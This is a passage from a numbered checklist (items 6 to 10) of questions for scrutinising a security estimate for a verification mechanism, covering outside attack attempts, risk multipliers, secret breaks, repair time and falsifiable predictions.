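6. **Who has tried to break the mechanism itself?** Ask for the names of outside teams, what access they had and how long they spent. Without these, treat "unbroken for three years" as if the mechanism were new.
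7. **Where did the adjustments come from?** Each multiplier should have a reason, and no two should cover the same risk. Ask how the answer changes if each one is halved or doubled.
8. **Does the estimate allow for secret breaks?** If so, it should give the assumed lead and the evidence for it.
9. **How long would a repair take, and who would have to act?** Count the time until the last machine has the fix, and check whether the prover could delay it.
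10. **What would prove the estimate wrong?** A useful estimate predicts something that people can check within a year or two, such as how many of ten similar mechanisms will fail under a funded attack.
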